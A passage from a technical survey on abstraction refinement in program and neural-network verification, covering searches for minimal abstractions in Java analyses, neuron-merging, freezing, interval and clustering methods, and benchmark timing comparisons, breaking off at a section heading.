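Liang and colleagues searched for minimal abstractions of Java programs. Their verifier checked for data races, in which two threads can access the same memory at the same time and at least one writes to it. To rule out a race, the analysis must determine which objects each variable may refer to. It can treat all calls to a method alike, or distinguish them by the sequence of calls that led to them. Tracking this history gives more precise answers, but the computation required grows exponentially with the history's length.

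The usual practice was to choose one history length for the whole program. Liang and colleagues let the length differ between the places where the program calls a method or creates an object. Each extra step of history at a place counts as one detail.

Their main algorithm, ActiveCoarsen, drops many details at once:

1. Start with all the details.
2. Keep each detail with probability α, drop the rest, and run the analysis.
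3. If the proof succeeds, continue with the reduced set. If it fails, return to the previous set and sample again.
4. When at most s + 1 details remain, try dropping them one at a time. Here s is the size of the largest minimal abstraction.

The choice of α involves a trade-off. A low value removes more details when the proof succeeds, but makes success less likely, since s needed details all survive with probability α^s. Liang and colleagues showed that α = e^(−1/s) balances the two. A sample then succeeds at least 1/e of the time, or about 37%. The expected number of calls is at most about

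e · s · ln n + s + 1

If two of 1,024 details are needed, this gives about 41, roughly twice the count for halving but far below 1,024.

In practice s is unknown, so the program lowers α after each success and raises it after each failure to bring the success rate to about 37%. Liang and colleagues did not verify the conditions that guarantee this adjustment converges, but it worked well in their experiments. When s is known, the algorithm always returns a minimal abstraction, though not necessarily the smallest one, and chance affects only the running time.

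They also designed a coarse-to-fine algorithm that tests random abstractions and adds the detail that appears most often in the successful ones. It finds a minimal abstraction only with high probability, has a larger bound on the number of calls, and was less effective in practice.

The table shows the results for the analysis that tracks call history. The baseline starts with the coarsest abstraction and adds every detail that could affect an unproved query. Both methods prove everything the finest abstraction can prove.

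| Program | All details | Added by the baseline | In the minimal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| tsp (route planning) | 4,754 | 3,170 | 27 |
| elevator (simulator) | 5,112 | 3,541 | 18 |
| hedc (web crawler) | 8,775 | 7,270 | 90 |
| weblech (website downloader) | 14,989 | 12,737 | 157 |
| lusearch (text search) | 16,801 | 14,864 | 250 |

The minimal abstractions contain 0.4% to 1.5% of the details, compared with 67% to 88% for the baseline. In a second analysis, which distinguishes objects by where the program created them, the minimal abstractions contain 0.5% to 2.3% of the details.

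These figures cover all the queries about a program, and a single query usually needs far fewer details. In the second analysis of hedc, 37 of 1,580 details were enough for all 1,013 queries. More than 80% needed only one detail, and the hardest needed nine.

The baseline is a weak comparison because it adds everything that might matter instead of repairing one counterexample at a time. A more careful loop would probably give results between the two columns. Still, the results show that ordinary programs can have very small sufficient abstractions, and that using them can save analysis time. On tsp, the analysis ran as fast with the minimal abstraction as with the coarsest one, and took significantly longer with the finest. Liang and colleagues don't report how long the search took.

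### Searching for the minimum: Zhang, Naik and Yang

Zhang and colleagues wanted to find the abstraction that proves a query with the least computation, or to show that no abstraction can prove it. Their algorithm, Tracer, is a form of CEGAR. The usual CEGAR loop searches for a refinement that removes the counterexample, whereas Tracer uses the counterexample to identify other abstractions that would fail in the same way and removes them all from the search.

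Tracer keeps track of every abstraction that might still work, and always tries one with the fewest details. If the proof succeeds, this abstraction is a minimum, because Tracer has already ruled out everything smaller. If the proof fails, a second analysis goes backwards through the counterexample to find a condition that guarantees the failure. Tracer then discards every abstraction that meets this condition. If none are left, no abstraction in the family can prove the query.

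Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a short program. It creates a closed file called x, makes y a second name for the same file, opens the file through x and closes it through y. The query is whether the file is closed at the end. Each detail is a variable that the analysis tracks to be certain which file the variable refers to.

- With no variables tracked, the analysis can't be certain that x refers to this file. After the call to open x, it therefore allows the file to be either open or closed, and it can't rule out an error when the program closes y. The backward analysis finds that every abstraction without x fails in this way.
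- With only x tracked, the analysis knows that the file is open, but not that closing y closes it. Every abstraction that includes x but not y fails in this way.
- With x and y tracked, the proof succeeds.

Three runs are enough, however many other variables the program has. Two are enough for the false query that the file is open at the end, because the first run rules out every abstraction without x and the second rules out the rest.

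In the example with details a to e, Tracer would avoid the loop's mistake because it can go back and try c on its own after a fails, whereas the loop could only add to a. Tracer would continue until it had ruled out every set smaller than {a, b} and every other pair it tried.

The backward analysis can require a lot of computation because its conditions may grow into long lists of alternatives. Zhang and colleagues keep at most five alternatives, which is safe because a shorter list only makes Tracer discard fewer abstractions. When they kept the full lists, every query timed out, even on the smallest program. Keeping only one alternative made each round fast but increased the number of rounds, while keeping ten made each round slower.

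Zhang and colleagues tested Tracer on seven Java programs with two analyses. The first, type-state analysis, checks whether objects are in the right state when the program uses them, as in the file example. They used an artificial property for this analysis to make the test demanding. The second, thread-escape analysis, checks whether only one thread can reach an object. Its details are the places where the program creates objects. The table gives the size of the minimum abstraction for the queries that Tracer proved.

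| Program | Type-state: all details | Average needed | Most needed | Thread-escape: all details | Average needed | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tsp | 569 | 2.3 | 3 | 6,175 | 1 | 1 |
| elevator | 352 | 2.8 | 4 | 6,180 | 1.1 | 2 |
| hedc | 1,400 | 2.9 | 5 | 7,326 | 1.4 | 5 |
| weblech | 2,993 | 3.3 | 4 | 7,663 | 6.1 | 16 |
| antlr | 16,563 | 10.9 | 20 | 7,748 | 1.9 | 87 |
| avrora | 37,797 | 50.2 | 84 | 10,151 | 2.1 | 96 |
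| lusearch | 14,508 | 16.5 | 34 | 7,395 | 1.7 | 18 |

Most queries again needed very little detail, but a few needed dozens of times more than the average. Because the search finds the minimum, no abstraction in the family could have proved these queries with less detail. The hardest query in avrora needed 96 details.

Tracer settled every type-state query, proving an average of 25% per program and showing that the rest were impossible to prove. For thread-escape analysis, it proved 38% and showed that 47% were impossible to prove, but left 15% unresolved after 1,000 minutes. "Impossible" means only that no abstraction in the family can prove the query, which may still be true. Zhang and colleagues inspected several of the unresolved queries by hand and found that all were true but beyond what the analysis could prove.

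Tracer took between 21 seconds and 5 minutes on average to prove a thread-escape query, depending on the program. On average, no more than about 14 proved queries in a program shared the same minimum abstraction, so an abstraction found for one query often won't be the best choice for the next.

*On Abstraction Refinement for Program Analyses in Datalog*, a later paper by Zhang, Mangal and colleagues, applies counterexample-guided refinement to analyses written in Datalog, a rule-based language that Liang and colleagues also used.

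### Minimising searches on neural networks

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies searches very similar to those of Liang and colleagues to neural networks, but it minimises activation patterns instead. An activation pattern fixes some neurons as active or inactive and leaves the others free. It covers all inputs that put the fixed neurons in the required states, and the verifier tries to prove that the network puts all these inputs in the same class. Fixing fewer neurons makes the pattern cover more inputs, so a minimal pattern gives a broader guarantee.

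In one test on an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, the initial pattern for the digit 0 fixed 751 neurons and covered 71.5% of the test images of that digit. Freeing neurons one at a time reduced the number of fixed neurons to 480 and raised coverage to 98.8% after 751 calls. Random coarsening reached 532 fixed neurons and 93.0% coverage after only 33 calls.

These patterns are far larger than the tiny abstractions found in Java programs. Even the smaller one fixes 64% of the original 751 neurons. With so many needed details, the bound for random coarsening rises to about 9,000 calls, far more than dropping neurons one at a time would need. The search took only 33 calls because it stopped early. Geng and colleagues describe the result as minimal, but confirming that would take at least 532 failed calls. The 480-neuron pattern may not be minimal either, because the program kept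 a neuron fixed whenever the verifier exceeded its five-minute limit.

They also tried adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the network misclassifies them. If such an input fits a pattern, the proof for that pattern must fail, so the pattern has to fix at least one neuron in a state that excludes the input. The method keeps every neuron that might do this. For the digit 0, it needed only 15 calls but left 618 neurons fixed.

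Hadad and colleagues use verifiers to find minimal circuits, and Bassan and colleagues use them to find minimal sets of input features. Neither group searches for the smallest abstraction of a network that suffices for a safety proof, and no work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do so.

### Why the smallest abstraction may not be the cheapest

Any sufficient abstraction already proves the property, so searching for a smaller one is worthwhile only if it brings some other benefit. Suppose the loop finds a sufficient abstraction that takes two minutes to check. Another 20 calls of one minute each might lead to one that takes one minute to check. The search would save time only if engineers repeated the check more than 20 times, for example after small changes to the system.

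Liang and colleagues had other reasons to look for minimal abstractions. A minimal abstraction shows which parts of a program matter for a property. The analysis can then model those parts in more depth, since it no longer spends effort on the rest.

The number of details also only roughly predicts how long a check takes. Zhang and colleagues rank abstractions by size because larger ones usually take longer to check, but extra detail can make a check faster by removing false behaviours that the verifier would otherwise have to explore. In an activation pattern, the verifier doesn't have to consider both the active and inactive cases for a fixed neuron, so the patterns with the fewest fixed neurons can be the hardest to check. Some abstract networks are faster to verify than the original even though they are larger.

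Finding a minimal abstraction can be slow because the search has to include failed checks, which may run until the time limit. With a five-minute limit, the 751 calls for the digit 0 could take up to about 63 hours. The random search's 33 calls would take less than three hours, but the pattern it finds fixes about 11% more neurons.

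## Merging and splitting neurons to verify a smaller network

The refinement loop works on a neural network if a program can remove neurons without ever lowering the output, which makes the smaller network an over-approximation. These methods are structural abstractions because they shrink the network itself, so the verifier doesn't have to change.

Elboher and colleagues designed the method that most later work builds on or competes with. Their program merges neurons to build the first abstraction and splits some of the merged neurons after each spurious counterexample.

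### Copying neurons before merging them

Before it merges two neurons, the program must determine whether raising their values raises or lowers the output. Many neurons do both because they affect the output along several paths, so the program replaces each hidden neuron with copies that each have a single effect. Increasing an "up" neuron can only raise the output, and increasing a "down" neuron can only lower it.

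1. Make two copies of each hidden neuron, both with its incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones.
2. Label the output "up". Then go back through the layers one at a time and divide each copy again, so that one version leads only to up neurons and the other only to down neurons.

Every hidden neuron now belongs to one of four classes:

| Outgoing weights | They lead to | Class | Incoming weights after a merge |
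|---|---|---|---|
| positive | up neurons | up | larger of the two |
| negative | down neurons | up | larger of the two |
| positive | down neurons | down | smaller of the two |
| negative | up neurons | down | smaller of the two |

The output stays the same, because every copy has the original neuron's value and each of its outgoing weights is kept in exactly one copy. However, the network can become up to four times as large, so the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network can turn into 1,200.

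### Why merging can only raise the output

The program may merge two neurons if they are in the same layer and the same class. For each incoming connection, the merged neuron takes the larger or smaller of the two weights, as in the table. Each of its outgoing weights is the sum of the two original ones.

Suppose two up neurons have values v and w, and positive weights a and b to some neuron in the next layer. Let m be the value of the merged neuron.

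1. Each incoming weight of the merged neuron is at least as large as the matching weight of either original. If the values from the previous layer are never negative, its weighted sum is at least as large as either original sum.
2. A larger sum never gives a smaller ReLU value, so m ≥ v and m ≥ w.
3. Therefore (a + b) · m ≥ a · v + b · w.

The next neuron receives at least as much input as before, and because it is an up neuron, the output can only rise or stay the same. The other three classes work in the same way. For example, if an up neuron has negative outgoing weights, increasing its value can only lower the neurons it feeds or leave them unchanged. Those are down neurons, so the output again rises or stays the same.

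The first step requires non-negative inputs. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, but a network's own inputs can be. For example, merging the two neurons in the earlier toy network, N(x) = max(0, x) + 2 · max(0, −x), would give one neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, so the merged network would compute 3 · max(0, x). At x = −1 this is 0, but N(−1) is 2, so the merged network isn't an over-approximation.

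Measuring the input from the bottom of its range fixes the problem. If x lies between −1 and 2, then z = x + 1 lies between 0 and 3, and the two neurons become max(0, z − 1) and max(0, 1 − z). The merged neuron takes the larger weight and the larger constant, so the network becomes 3 · max(0, z + 1). This abstraction is sound but very coarse, since its output reaches 12 while the full network's output never exceeds 2.

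### A worked example

Elboher and colleagues illustrate the loop with three up neurons that share two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Here both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

| Neuron | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | 4 |

All three neurons have their highest values at the input (1, 0), where they equal 1, 4 and 2. The full network's highest output is therefore 3 · 1 + 5 · 4 + 4 · 2 = 31.

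If the program merges all three, the new neuron has incoming weights 4 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 12. The merged network computes 12 · max(0, 4x₁ − x₂), which peaks at 48.

Suppose the limit is 40. The verifier returns the counterexample (1, 0), which is spurious because the full network gives only 31 there. The program now has to choose a neuron to split off. For each original neuron and each of its incoming connections, it multiplies two differences:

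- the difference between the original weight and the merged weight
- the difference between the neuron's value and the merged neuron's value, both computed on the counterexample

A neuron's score is its largest product. Neuron 1 has a value of 1, compared with 4 for the merged neuron, and its weight from x₁ is 1 instead of 4, so its score is 3 · 3 = 9. Neuron 3 scores 2 · 2 = 4. Neuron 2 scores 0 because it has the same incoming weights as the merged neuron.

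The program therefore splits off neuron 1 and leaves neurons 2 and 3 merged. The new peak is 3 · 1 + 9 · 4 = 39, which is below 40, so the proof succeeds with two neurons.

If the limit is 36, the same split isn't enough. The input (1, 0) is still a spurious counterexample, so the program splits neuron 3 from neuron 2 and ends up with all three neurons. But two would have sufficed, as the peaks of all the possible groupings show:

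| Grouping | Peak |
|---|---|
| all separate | 31 |
| 1 and 3 merged | 34 |
| 2 and 3 merged | 39 |
| 1 and 2 merged | 40 |
| all merged | 48 |

The best first split separated neuron 2, which had a score of 0. Neuron 2 has the largest incoming weights, so it determines the weights of any group it belongs to and inflates the contributions of the others. The score only measures how badly the merged neuron represents each original neuron, so it doesn't capture this effect. Once the program has separated neuron 1 from neuron 3, it never merges them again.

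As on a finite hardware model, the loop always stops if the verifier does. In the worst case it returns to the network with all its copies, which can be four times larger than the one the engineers wanted to check. A failed search therefore takes more computation here than in the hardware version.

### Choosing the first abstraction

The simplest way to start is to merge all the neurons the rule allows. This leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, whatever the original size, but such a small network may need many refinements.

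Elboher and colleagues also tried a second method, which uses a set of sample inputs that satisfy P to stop merging earlier. After every merge, the program checks whether the output stays within the limit on all the samples, and it stops when one fails. For each pair of neurons, it finds the largest difference between matching incoming weights, and it merges the pair for which this number is smallest. In the example, the numbers are 3 for neurons 1 and 2, 2 for neurons 2 and 3, and 1 for neurons 1 and 3, so the program merges neurons 1 and 3 first.

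As published, however, the procedure doesn't undo the merge that makes a sample fail. With a limit of 36 and the sample (1, 0), the first merge gives 34, which is below the limit. The procedure then merges the remaining two neurons, gets 48 and stops. If it undid this last merge, it could prove the property immediately.

On the ACAS Xu networks, merging everything was almost always faster than the second method. Elboher and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the second method should need fewer refinements. They suggest the extra checks take little time because the verifier can solve such coarse networks easily. This may not hold for networks where even a coarse check is slow.

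### Freezing neurons and undoing steps in order

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool called NARv that keeps the same loop but changes how it removes and restores neurons.

NARv first changes the four-class method by making fewer copies of neurons. Suppose a neuron has outgoing weights of 2 to an up neuron, 4 to a down neuron and −1 to another up neuron. The four-class method makes three copies of it, one for each combination of weight sign and destination type. NARv makes only two. The up copy keeps the weight of 2, and the down copy keeps the weights of 4 and −1, because both lower the output when the neuron's value rises.

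Two classes are enough because merging still never adds weights of opposite signs. An up neuron's weights to other up neurons are always positive, and its weights to down neurons are always negative, so when the program merges two up neurons, the weights it adds for each destination have the same sign. The network at most doubles in size, and merging everything leaves at most two neurons per hidden layer.

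The second change is freezing, which replaces an up neuron with its upper bound or a down neuron with its lower bound. The neuron is now a constant, so the program can delete it and add its contribution to the constants of the next layer. In the three-neuron example, freezing neuron 1 at its maximum of 1 replaces its contribution with the constant 3 · 1 = 3.

Freezing all three neurons leaves no hidden neurons and gives 3 + 20 + 8 = 31, the true maximum. The result is exact only because all three neurons peak at the same input. In the toy network, where the two neurons are never active together, freezing both gives the constant 4 from the first section, twice the true maximum.

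Unlike a frozen neuron, a merged neuron still responds to the input. At (0, 1), the merged three-neuron network gives 0, just like the full network, while the frozen version still gives 31. The difference matters if these neurons are part of a larger network whose other neurons peak at (0, 1). Freezing does better in an example from Liu and colleagues. On one input, the full network gives 5, merging two neurons raises the output to 15, and freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

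NARv chooses between freezing and merging by estimating how much accuracy each would lose. It takes the midpoint of each neuron's bounds as the neuron's typical value and selects the neuron with the lowest midpoint. In the example, this is neuron 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. The estimated loss from freezing a neuron is the distance between its midpoint and the constant, which is also 0.5 here. For a merge, NARv computes the relative change in each neuron's incoming weights, multiplies it by that neuron's midpoint and adds the two results. This gives about 0.67 for merging neuron 1 with neuron 2 and 0.37 for merging it with neuron 3. NARv would therefore merge neurons 1 and 3, which is again the best pair.

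Freezing requires bounds on each neuron. Recomputing them after every step would be slow, so NARv computes them once, on the full network. Liu and colleagues proved that these bounds remain usable, even though a change in an early layer can push values in later layers above them. Any sequence of merges and freezes gives the same network as a reordered sequence in which all the freezes come first, starting with the last layer. The reordered sequence freezes each neuron before changing any earlier layer, when the neuron's original bounds still hold.

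The order of merges in neighbouring layers does affect the result, however. Suppose two up neurons, A and B, lead to two others, C and D, with these weights:

| | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|
| from A | 3 | 1 |
| from B | 1 | 3 |

If the program merges C and D first, the weights from A and B to the merged neuron are both 3, and merging A and B then adds them to get 6. If it merges A and B first, their combined weights to C and D are both 4, and merging C and D then keeps the maximum, 4. Both networks are over-approximations, but the second is tighter.

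This also restricts the order in which the program can undo its steps. Suppose it merged C and D first, and then A and B. To split C and D again, it would have to restore the separate weights from A and from B, but those neurons no longer exist, so it has to split A and B first.

NARv records such constraints in a dependency graph. A merge depends on the merges that produced its parts and on earlier merges in adjacent layers. Every step also depends on earlier freezes in later layers. Without this last rule, the program could unfreeze a neuron while a change in an earlier layer was still increasing its inputs. The neuron's value could then exceed the constant that had replaced it, and the refinement step would make the network coarser.

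The program may undo any step that no remaining step depends on. Liu and colleagues proved that the refined network's output then always lies between the outputs of the full network and the previous abstraction. NARv undoes the permitted step with the largest estimated effect on neuron values under the counterexample. It repeats this until the counterexample disappears, and only then calls the verifier again.

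### Changing the limit as well as the network

Merging neurons can be useless even on a tiny network. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two neurons and one input between 20 and 21. The incoming weights are 10 and 1, the outgoing weights are 3 and 4, and the output limit is 800. The full network computes 34x, which is at most 714. The merged network computes 70x, which is at least 1,400, so every input is a spurious counterexample. The only possible refinement restores the full network, so merging and refining takes longer than checking the full network directly.

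Their method can also raise the limit, c. If the merged network's output is always at least d higher than the full network's, proving that the merged network stays at or below c + d shows that the full network stays at or below c. In the example, Cohen and colleagues subtract the full network's highest output from the merged network's lowest and get d = 1,400 − 714 = 686. The merged network's output is at most 1,470, which is below the new limit of 1,486, so the proof succeeds without refinement.

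The example is a little artificial, because the bound of 714 proves the property on its own. The method saves work only when the gap between two networks is easier to bound than the full network's output.

### Replacing neurons with intervals

CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for formal verification, contains a different construction that needs no copies or classes. Ladner and Althoff (2023) observe in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* that the outputs of many neurons barely change over the inputs in P. Their program removes these neurons and records the resulting uncertainty as an interval.

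For each layer, the program does the following:

1. Compute lower and upper bounds for every neuron, using the bounds of the previous layer.
2. Put neurons into the same group, or "bucket", if all their possible values lie within a tolerance δ of some number y.
3. Delete the neurons in the buckets. For each deleted neuron, multiply its interval by its outgoing weights and add the result to the constants of the next layer.

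Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, work through a small case. Three neurons have the bounds [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute

1 · [0, 0] + 1 · [0, 0] − 5 · [0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45]

The program deletes all three and adds this interval to the output neuron's constant. The smaller network gives a range of outputs for each input, and that range always contains the full network's output.

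This has more in common with freezing neurons than with merging similar ones, although Ladner and Althoff describe it as merging. The error depends only on the width of each neuron's own interval, so two neurons can be very different and still cause little error if each stays nearly constant. CORA keeps both bounds of the interval, whereas NARv keeps only the one that raises the output. CORA therefore covers the output in both directions and doesn't have to determine which neurons push it up or down.

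Buckets can be static or dynamic. Static buckets use the values at which the activation function levels off, which are 0 for ReLU, 0 and 1 for the S-shaped sigmoid, and −1 and 1 for the similar tanh function. With ReLU and a tolerance of 0, the program deletes only neurons that are inactive for every input in P, which causes no error. Dynamic buckets are centred on the midpoints of the neurons' own bounds, so they can also capture neurons that stay nearly constant at some other value.

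The program starts by keeping only a very small share of the neurons and adjusts δ to match. If the proof fails, it keeps a larger share and tries again, until it is back at the full network. This refinement doesn't use counterexamples. The tolerance strongly affects how many proofs still succeed. On a sigmoid network for MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.005, a tolerance of 0.1 preserved only 69% of the proofs possible on the full network, while a tolerance of 0.005 preserved them all.

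This method is sound, but Ladner and Althoff's implementation is incomplete because their verifier encloses each layer's possible values in a simple geometric shape, which can be too coarse even for the full network. Most other verifiers would also work, because an interval constant is equivalent to an extra input with a limited range, which they can handle.

A smaller network is valid only for the inputs in P, because the intervals depend on them. It remains valid for any subset of P, so a verifier that divides P into smaller regions can use the same network for each one. By contrast, the 2020 merging rule holds for all non-negative inputs, but only for proving an upper limit on a single output.

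Two groups used the construction in 2025. Bassan and colleagues used it to build the small networks for their search for explanations. Elboher, Isac and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that an independent program can check, since verifiers may contain bugs. One part of such a proof shows that the small network over-approximates the full one, and the other shows that the small network satisfies the property. A checker can confirm the first part by recomputing each interval. Their paper describes work in progress and has no evaluation yet.

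### Convolutional networks

Networks for images usually contain convolutional layers, in which each neuron receives values only from a small patch of the previous layer. Within a convolutional layer, neurons that detect the same feature share one set of weights. Many of these networks also have max-pooling layers, where each neuron outputs the largest value in a patch.

Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, remove connections instead of merging neurons. Their program computes bounds for all the neurons in a deep convolutional or max-pooling layer. It then cuts the connections leading into these neurons and treats them as inputs that can take any value within their bounds. It can also delete any earlier part of the network that no longer affects the output.

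Like freeing a variable in localization reduction, this gives an over-approximation, but the neurons no longer depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both equal an input x between −1 and 1, and the output is their difference, which is always 0. If the program cuts the connection to one of them, that neuron can be −1 while the other is 1, so the output can reach 2. This is enough to prove that the output is at most 5, but not that it is at most 1.

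To refine the network, the program reconnects some of the neurons and restores the earlier neurons that feed into them. In a convolutional network, the restored neurons form a cone that widens from a small patch towards the image. In a fully connected network, reconnecting a single neuron would restore every earlier layer in full, so Ostrovsky and colleagues expect little benefit.

When a counterexample is spurious, the program restores neurons in an order set in advance, for example by their distance from the centre of the image or by their average value on test images of the same class. Ostrovsky and colleagues compared five such rankings with a random order and found that the choice made little difference overall. True properties usually needed few refinements, whereas real violations often required the full network. Barner and colleagues had found a similar pattern in hardware.

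If the verifier is sound and complete, so is this method.

The interval construction also works on convolutional networks, since a convolution is a linear layer in which most weights are 0. Large areas of an image often have similar colours, so dynamic buckets can hold many pixels. In one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck, 21 buckets were enough for all 3,072 input values.

### Clustering neurons that behave alike

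All the methods described so far guarantee an over-approximation. Another group looks for neurons that behave alike on real data, which gives a weaker guarantee.

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs a network on a set of sample inputs and records each neuron's values. It then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group neurons with similar values. It keeps the most typical neuron in each group, adds the other neurons' outgoing weights to that neuron's, and deletes the other neurons. If the neurons in every group have identical values on the samples, the smaller network gives the same outputs as the full one on those samples. On other inputs, its outputs may be higher or lower, so a proof about the smaller network doesn't automatically carry over to the full one.

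To transfer a proof, Ashok and colleagues measure how far each neuron's values are from those of the neuron that replaces it. They then take the bounds that the DeepPoly verifier computed on the smaller network and widen them by these distances. They present the transfer as sound, but the distances come only from the sample inputs.

For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) outputs x. If the only sample is x = 0, where both neurons are 0, the program merges them with a distance of 0. Their outgoing weights, 1 and −1, add up to 0, so the smaller network outputs 0 everywhere. Widening its bounds by 0 would seem to prove that the full network's output never exceeds 0.5 for x between −1 and 1, although it reaches 1. For a proof about the smaller network to carry over soundly to the full one, the distances must hold for every input in the region.

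The transfer can also fail because the widened bounds become too loose. On an MNIST network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly could prove robustness for 197 of 200 images. After the program removed 13% of the neurons, the transferred proofs covered 195 images. After it removed 19%, DeepPoly could still prove the smaller network robust for 196 images, but none of the proofs transferred. Ashok and colleagues suggest that the smaller network could instead replace the original, so that the proof applies directly to the network in use.

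*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) extends the idea by replacing a neuron with a weighted combination of several others. For instance, if one neuron's value is always twice another's, clustering may keep both because their values differ. The new method deletes the first neuron and adds twice its outgoing weights to those of the second. Finding the best neurons to keep is NP-complete, so the method either removes neurons greedily or keeps those whose values vary most across the samples.

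Chau and colleagues also compared two kinds of similarity between neurons, similar values on data and similar incoming weights. Using similar weights allows guarantees that don't depend on particular inputs, but using similar values gave much more accurate small networks on typical data. Chau and colleagues prove a bound on the error but call it "still not very practical". In their experiments, the error on new data never exceeded the error on the samples, but this is evidence only about typical inputs.

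### Which networks the methods cover

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Activation functions | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging (Elboher and colleagues) | all non-negative inputs, one upper limit | ReLU | fully connected, one output |
| Merging and freezing (Liu and colleagues) | inputs in P, one upper limit | ReLU | fully connected, one output |
| Intervals (Ladner and Althoff) | inputs in P, all outputs | any that act on one neuron at a time | fully connected and convolutional |
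| Cutting connections (Ostrovsky and colleagues) | inputs in P | ReLU and max-pooling | convolutional |
| Clustering (Ashok and colleagues) | error measured on sample inputs | ReLU | fully connected |

The merging argument needs only an activation function that never decreases and never goes below 0. The sigmoid also meets both conditions, so the restriction to ReLU isn't necessary. Tanh fails the second condition, and its negative values would break the argument in the next layer.

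The restriction to one output is less severe than it looks. Ashok and colleagues object that the method grows exponentially with the number of outputs, but for a robustness check, the encoding from the first section needs only one extra neuron for each rival class and one to add them up. Chau and colleagues make the stronger objection that the smaller network then has the property built into it, so engineers can't reuse it to check a different property.

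None of these methods, as published, covers the attention layers of language models. They all assume that the network multiplies values computed from its input only by fixed weights, but attention multiplies those values by each other.

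## How much time smaller networks save

Smaller networks usually take less time to check, but the refinement loop has to build each one and may have to check many. The loop saves time only if building and checking them all takes less time than checking the full network once. Researchers test this by running a verifier on the same queries, once on the full network and once inside the loop.

### The first comparison

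Elboher and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on the ACAS Xu networks. They used Marabou, a sound and complete verifier built around the Reluplex search of Katz and colleagues, and allowed 20 hours per query. In the first set of queries, they checked two properties on each of the 45 networks. In the second, they checked robustness around 20 inputs per network, allowing each input value to change by up to 0.1.

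| | Two properties | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved on the full network | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with the loop | 58 | 805 |
| Median time on the full network | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with the loop | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the final network (full network: 310) | 385 | 104 |

On the first set, the loop solved 23 more queries and its median time was about 61 times lower. On the second set, its median time was about 580 times lower, but it solved 88 fewer queries.

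Both medians cover only the queries solved both ways, so they leave out the loop's failures, which dominate the total time on the robustness queries. Saving 15 seconds on each of 805 queries adds up to about 3.4 hours. The loop ran for 20 hours without an answer on each of the 88 queries that only the full-network check solved, or 1,760 hours in total. The average saving may well be larger than the median, but it would have to be around two hours per query to offset those 1,760 hours, or less after subtracting the time the full-network check spent on the same 88 queries.

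The two approaches would probably work better together. An engineer could run the loop for a minute and switch to the full network if there is no answer. Elboher and colleagues didn't test this combination.

The time limit also affects the first set's median. Marabou's median of 63,671 seconds (17.7 hours) is close to the 20-hour limit. A ten-hour limit would have excluded more than half of the queries in this comparison, and the ratio could have been very different.

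The final networks in the first set were larger on average than the full one, which can happen because the method copies neurons before it merges them. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were easier to check because many of the original neurons were still merged. A separate run compared the two ways of building the first abstraction. When the program began by merging everything it could, the final networks averaged 269 neurons.

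### Image classifiers and a second verifier

Liu and colleagues tested NARv with two verifiers, Marabou and Planet, both sound and complete. They used an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 100. For each size of pixel change, they checked robustness with 25 queries on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10, allowing ten hours per query. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the number of solved queries in brackets.

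| Pixel change | Marabou | NARv with Marabou | Planet | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 60 (25) | 100 (25) | 366 (25) | 119 (25) |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 7,085 (22) | 972 (25) | 1,182 (25) | 260 (25) |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 17,063 (15) | 2,458 (25) | 1,143 (25) | 454 (25) |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 28,465 (7) | 8,057 (20) | 1,276 (25) | 586 (25) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 8,824 (12) | 1,582 (12) | 34,642 (1) | 12,682 (8) |
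| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 28,516 (4) | 12,545 (8) | 36,000 (0) | 19,097 (7) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 36,000 (0) | 15,242 (7) | 36,000 (0) | 15,250 (3) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 36,000 (0) | 15,201 (7) | 36,000 (0) | 21,187 (3) |

With Marabou, NARv's largest time saving was 86.3%, on MNIST with a pixel change of 0.03. On the easiest MNIST setting, NARv took 65% longer than Marabou alone, or about 39 seconds more per query. Liu and colleagues say their method may not help with very easy queries and suggest trying a quick incomplete check first. With Planet, NARv saved time in all eight settings.

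These averages include queries that ran out of time. Liu and colleagues appear to count each one as ten hours, since the average is 36,000 seconds wherever a verifier solved nothing. This makes the percentages hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10 with a pixel change of 0.003, for example, NARv with Marabou left five of the twelve queries unsolved. Those five account for 15,000 of the 15,242 seconds in the average, so the seven solved queries took only about seven minutes each. Marabou alone solved none of the twelve in ten hours. The reported saving of 57.7% is therefore far too low for the seven queries that NARv solved, and it doesn't show whether NARv would save time on the other five.

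The last two entries for NARv with Planet don't fit this way of counting. Nine unsolved queries at ten hours each would bring the average to at least 27,000 seconds, but the table lists 15,250 and 21,187. Some runs may have stopped early without an answer, or the table may contain an error.

### Which verifier to compare with

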